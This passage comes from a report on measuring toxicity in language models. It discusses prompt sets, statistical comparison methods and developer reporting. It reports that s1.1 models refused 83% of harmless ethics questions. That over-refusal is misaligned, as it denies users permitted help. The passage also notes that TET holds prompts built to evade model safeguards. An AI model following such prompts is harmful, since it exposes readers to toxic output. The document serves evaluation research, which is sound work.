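| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 12.6% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 28.3% | 63.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 7.7% | 49.2% |
| s1.1 7B | 40.3% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B Instruct | 21.3% | 67.2% |
| s1.1 14B | 44.8% | 67.3% |

With the neutral instruction, the rates range from 3% to 45%. Even the gap between 3.2% and 7.7% is about five standard errors with one reply per prompt, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The earlier finding that reasoning training makes models more toxic does not always hold, since R1-Distill-Qwen 7B was much less toxic in this table than its instruction-tuned counterpart.

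More provocative instructions don't always make a better test. The two 14B models differ by 23 points with the neutral instruction and by almost nothing with the encouraging one. Switching from the neutral instruction to the encouraging one also reverses the order of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and s1.1 7B.

Toxic prompts can push base models so close to the top of the scale that they can't be ranked. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison of base and instruction-tuned models, the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B both had a toxicity figure of about 99% on toxic prompts. Their instruction-tuned versions differed by about 16 points on the same prompts, but by only two points on harmless ones.

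### Prejudice without swearwords

Other prompts are meant to draw out politely worded prejudice. For *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half of them toxic and half harmless. They gave GPT-3 examples to imitate, collecting 20 to 50 of each kind for each group. The harmless examples came from blogs and news articles, and the toxic ones from hate forums and Reddit. Only 1.8% of the statements GPT-3 wrote contain a slur or swearword.

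For about 14,000 of the statements, Hartvigsen and colleagues also used a toxicity classifier to guide GPT-3's output. They chose words by adding, with equal weight, the log probability that GPT-3 gave the next word and the log probability that the classifier would label the sentence wrongly. This favours insults that the classifier labels harmless and harmless sentences that it labels toxic.

ToxiGen was built to improve classifiers, but other researchers later turned its statements into prompts in different ways, so their results differ. Meta's Llama 2 chat models had toxicity rates near zero on ToxiGen, while Zhang and colleagues, who developed Self-Reflective Detoxification, found rates of 34% to 40% for four open assistants. Those rates are high but differ little between the assistants. The scorer also has to detect prejudice that is politely worded, which is one reason the DExperts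 result on ToxiGen in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* is hard to interpret.

### Prompts from real conversations

Luong, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Toxicity in Large Language Models*, built a test set called TET from prompts that people had really typed. They used HateBERT, a classifier, to search more than a million public conversations with 25 models, and found 6,571 opening prompts that had drawn hateful replies. They then gave these prompts to five open models and ranked the prompts by the replies' Perspective scores. TET contains the top 1,000 prompts for each of six kinds of toxicity, or 2,546 prompts after duplicates were removed. Some are attempts to get round a model's safeguards.

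Average toxicity on TET ranged from 17.9 out of 100 for Llama 2 70B Chat to 58.5 for OpenChat 3.5. Luong and colleagues also compared TET with a sample of ToxiGen prompts that were about as toxic themselves:

| Model | Average toxicity, ToxiGen sample | Average toxicity, TET |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 5.3 | 24.4 |
| Orca 2 7B | 8.3 | 41.8 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 11.8 | 23.0 |
| Zephyr 7B | 18.5 | 53.9 |

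The scores of these four models span 31 points on TET and 13 on the ToxiGen sample. The two tests also rank the models differently. Llama 2 comes third on ToxiGen, which uses statements about minorities, and first on TET. The ranking also changes with the mix of prompts within TET. On 97 prompts that share one template for evading safeguards, ChatGPT scored 58.3 and Orca 2 scored 25.8, the reverse of their overall order.

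The way Luong and colleagues chose the prompts probably exaggerates the spread. They kept prompts on which five of the tested models did badly, and the three highest scores belong to models from that group. The other models' scores cover a narrower range, from 17.9 to 44.4. Choosing prompts with one group of models and comparing a different group would be fairer.

### Many languages

Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, extended the RealToxicityPrompts approach to 17 languages. They collected over 100 million web documents and made 25,000 prompts per language the same way, except that they halved documents instead of sentences. The prompts are therefore much longer, averaging about 400 tokens. Toxic web text was so scarce in nine languages that they added machine translations, which make up about 17% of the whole set.

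The test covered 62 models, with 5,000 prompts per language and ten continuations of each prompt. Average toxicity ranged from 0.078 for Llama 2 13B Chat to 0.328 for Pythia 6.9B, a base model. Much of this variation was between base models and assistants. Models trained on the same preference data with different methods, including DPO, differed very little. This is fairly good evidence that the methods have similar effects, because the test used enough texts to detect differences that a small test might have missed.

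The models' ranking still depends on which summary figure is used. On prompts in the languages with the most training text, GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest average toxicity of six multilingual models (0.197) but the lowest toxicity probability (26.4%). Its toxic continuations may have been concentrated on fewer prompts.

Machine translation can also change the test. *Aya Model* (2024) reports that the same English prompts, once translated, consistently score as more toxic in some languages than in others. For *RTP-LX* (de Wynter, Watts and colleagues, 2024), professional translators therefore adapted about 1,000 of the RealToxicityPrompts for 28 languages and could replace American references with local ones. For most languages, the team also wrote 50 to 100 new prompts that contain no profanity, are hard to translate and touch on something locally sensitive. For example, a question about the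 role of a monarch could draw an answer that offends Thai readers.

De Wynter and colleagues used RTP-LX to test how well models judge toxicity, but others use it to test what models write. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) compares several versions of an 8-billion-weight Llama. On the English prompts, the instruction-tuned model failed 2.3% of the time, and an "ablated" version, probably one without its tendency to refuse, failed 8.0% of the time. The versions with extra safety training failed between 0.5% and 0.9% of the time. If each version wrote one reply to about 1,000 prompts, those rates represent about five to nine failures, too few to rank the versions. RTP-LX therefore already has a floor effect for some models, even though it was designed to be difficult.

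*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*, by Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, lists five prompt sets for testing what models write: RealToxicityPrompts, RTP-LX, PolygloToxicityPrompts, TET and a French set of 50,000 prompts. Three of the five cover only one language. The survey describes evaluation methods as fragmented, and cites evidence that models become much easier to provoke into toxic replies as a conversation gets longer, which a test of single replies would miss.

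### Provocation and ordinary use

One objection to hard prompts is that they measure how a model behaves when provoked, and most users don't provoke it. TET's prompts come from real conversations, but Luong and colleagues kept only about one prompt for every 400 conversations. Jain and colleagues found that their web prompts drew more toxic output than translated messages from users of real assistants did.

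A model that does better on hard prompts can be worse in ordinary use. Suppose one in 1,000 messages from ordinary users is provocative. Model A gives toxic replies to 20% of the provocative messages and 0.01% of the others, while model B gives them to 10% and 0.03%. On a test made up only of provocative messages, B gives half as many toxic replies as A. But across 100,000 messages from ordinary users, B gives about 40 toxic replies and A about 30.

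The objection is therefore right about any claim that a hard-set score represents what users will see. It is weaker against detoxification research, where researchers often want to know whether a method had any effect at all and can find out with far fewer texts by using a hard set. Developers also need to know what happens when someone provokes the model. They can measure toxicity in both ordinary use and under provocation by testing a large random sample of ordinary prompts alongside the hard set and reporting the two results separately.

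### Comparing models prompt by prompt

Ordinary prompts still produce few toxic texts. A paired test makes better use of those few than a comparison of totals does, because it compares the two models' results on each prompt.

In an invented example, a baseline and a new model each write one continuation for the same 10,000 prompts:

| | New model toxic | New model harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
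| Baseline toxic | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Baseline harmless | 12 | 9,938 | 9,950 |
| Total | 32 | 9,968 | 10,000 |

The toxicity rate is 0.50% for the baseline and 0.32% for the new model. To test whether this gap could be due to chance, researchers divide it by its standard error to get a figure called z. A z above about 2 or below about -2 is significant at the usual 5% level.

unpaired z ≈ (50 − 32) / √(50 + 32) = 2.0

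paired z = (30 − 12) / √(30 + 12) = 2.8

The paired version, McNemar's test, uses only the 42 prompts on which one model was toxic and the other wasn't. The 20 prompts that drew toxic text from both models don't show which is better, but the unpaired test counts them in both totals, which adds to the standard error. By the unpaired test, two equally toxic models would produce a gap this large about 5% of the time, compared with 0.5% by the paired test. To reach a z of 2.8 without pairing, each model would have to continue about 19,400 prompts.

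The gain from pairing depends on how often both models fail on the same prompts. If all prompts were equally risky, we would expect the two models in the example to both fail on less than one prompt in 10,000, and pairing would make almost no difference. But five different models all failed on the same 1,225 prompts, which suggests that risk is concentrated in certain prompts, so pairing should usually help.

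With several continuations per prompt, researchers can calculate the difference dᵢ between the two models' toxic fractions on each prompt i. For n prompts, the standard error of the average difference is:

standard error = (standard deviation of the dᵢ) / √n

Most researchers already give both models the same prompts, so a paired test requires no extra text. But readers can run one on a published comparison only if the authors release the results for each prompt.

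### Choosing which texts people read

Researchers can check a classifier against human ratings by using a sample weighted toward high-scoring texts, as Welbl and colleagues did. For each band of scores, they multiply the share of texts that people judged toxic by the band's share of the model's whole output, then add up the results.

Suppose a model writes 100,000 texts and people rate 150 from each of two bands:

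| Classifier score | Texts written | Texts rated | Judged toxic | Estimated toxic texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 1,000 | 150 | 60 | 400 |
| Below 0.5 | 99,000 | 150 | 1 | 660 |

The estimated toxicity rate is 1,060 in 100,000, or about 1.1%. Without the weights, it would be 61 out of 300, or about 20%. A random sample of 300 texts would have contained only about three from the upper band, so oversampling that band gives a much better estimate of how many flagged texts are truly toxic.

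It is much worse at measuring what the classifier misses. More than half of the estimate comes from a single text in the lower band, and the true number of toxic texts there could be anywhere from about 20 to 3,600. Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by dividing the lower band, for example at 0.1, and rating more texts from the part where missed toxicity is most likely.

Welbl and colleagues preferred this design to asking raters which of two texts is less toxic. Side-by-side comparisons can emphasise small differences between two harmless texts, while weighted ratings estimate how toxic a model's output is overall. But raters see far more abuse than they would in a random sample. DeepMind let its raters opt out or split their time between this and other work.

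### Checks on the comparison

A second classifier helps if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. Jain and colleagues scored their English results with both Perspective and Llama Guard, and the scores correlated at 0.78. Perspective was better at detecting open abuse and Llama Guard at detecting subtler unsafe text. If a detoxified model improves on Perspective but not on Llama Guard, it may have become more polite without becoming less prejudiced.

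The same version of the scorer must score every text in a comparison, so Jain and colleagues and Pozzobon and colleagues both warn against copying scores from earlier papers.

A model can also get a low toxicity score by writing very little. BLOOMZ 560M was the least toxic of the multilingual models that Jain and colleagues compared, but its continuations averaged only 96 characters, compared with 524 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers suspect that its short, poor-quality text explains the low score. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) guards against this by reporting fluency, variety and scores on multilingual exams alongside three measures of toxicity.

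Toxicity results should include a separate refusal rate, because a model that refuses every request would have a perfect toxicity score. A higher refusal rate doesn't guarantee lower toxicity, though. In tests by Kini and colleagues, the s1.1 models refused 83% of harmless questions about ethics, compared with 0.5% for the instruction-tuned models, yet they were more than twice as toxic on the hard prompts.

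### What developers report

Developers' own reports now rarely include a figure for toxicity. Kini and colleagues checked the reports for eight groups of models, including Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's o1 and Qwen3, and found safety tests for five groups but toxicity tests for none. (Their table overlooks the rate that OpenAI published for GPT-4, mentioned earlier.)

OpenAI instead reports how often its models break its rules on hate and harassment. Its standard tests no longer separate recent models, but its difficult ones can. On the difficult harassment cases, failure rates for four successive models ranged from 18% to 29%. By the sample-size formula given earlier, OpenAI would need about 230 cases per model to distinguish 18% from 29%, and about 2,700 per model to distinguish 18% from 21%.

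These figures are more useful for comparing OpenAI's models with each other than with another company's. Another company's failure rate would be comparable only if it came from the same prompts, rules and grader. Comparisons with OpenAI's older models can also be unfair, because OpenAI has taken difficult prompts from conversations in which those models misbehaved. A new model may do better partly because the prompts weren't chosen to expose its weaknesses.
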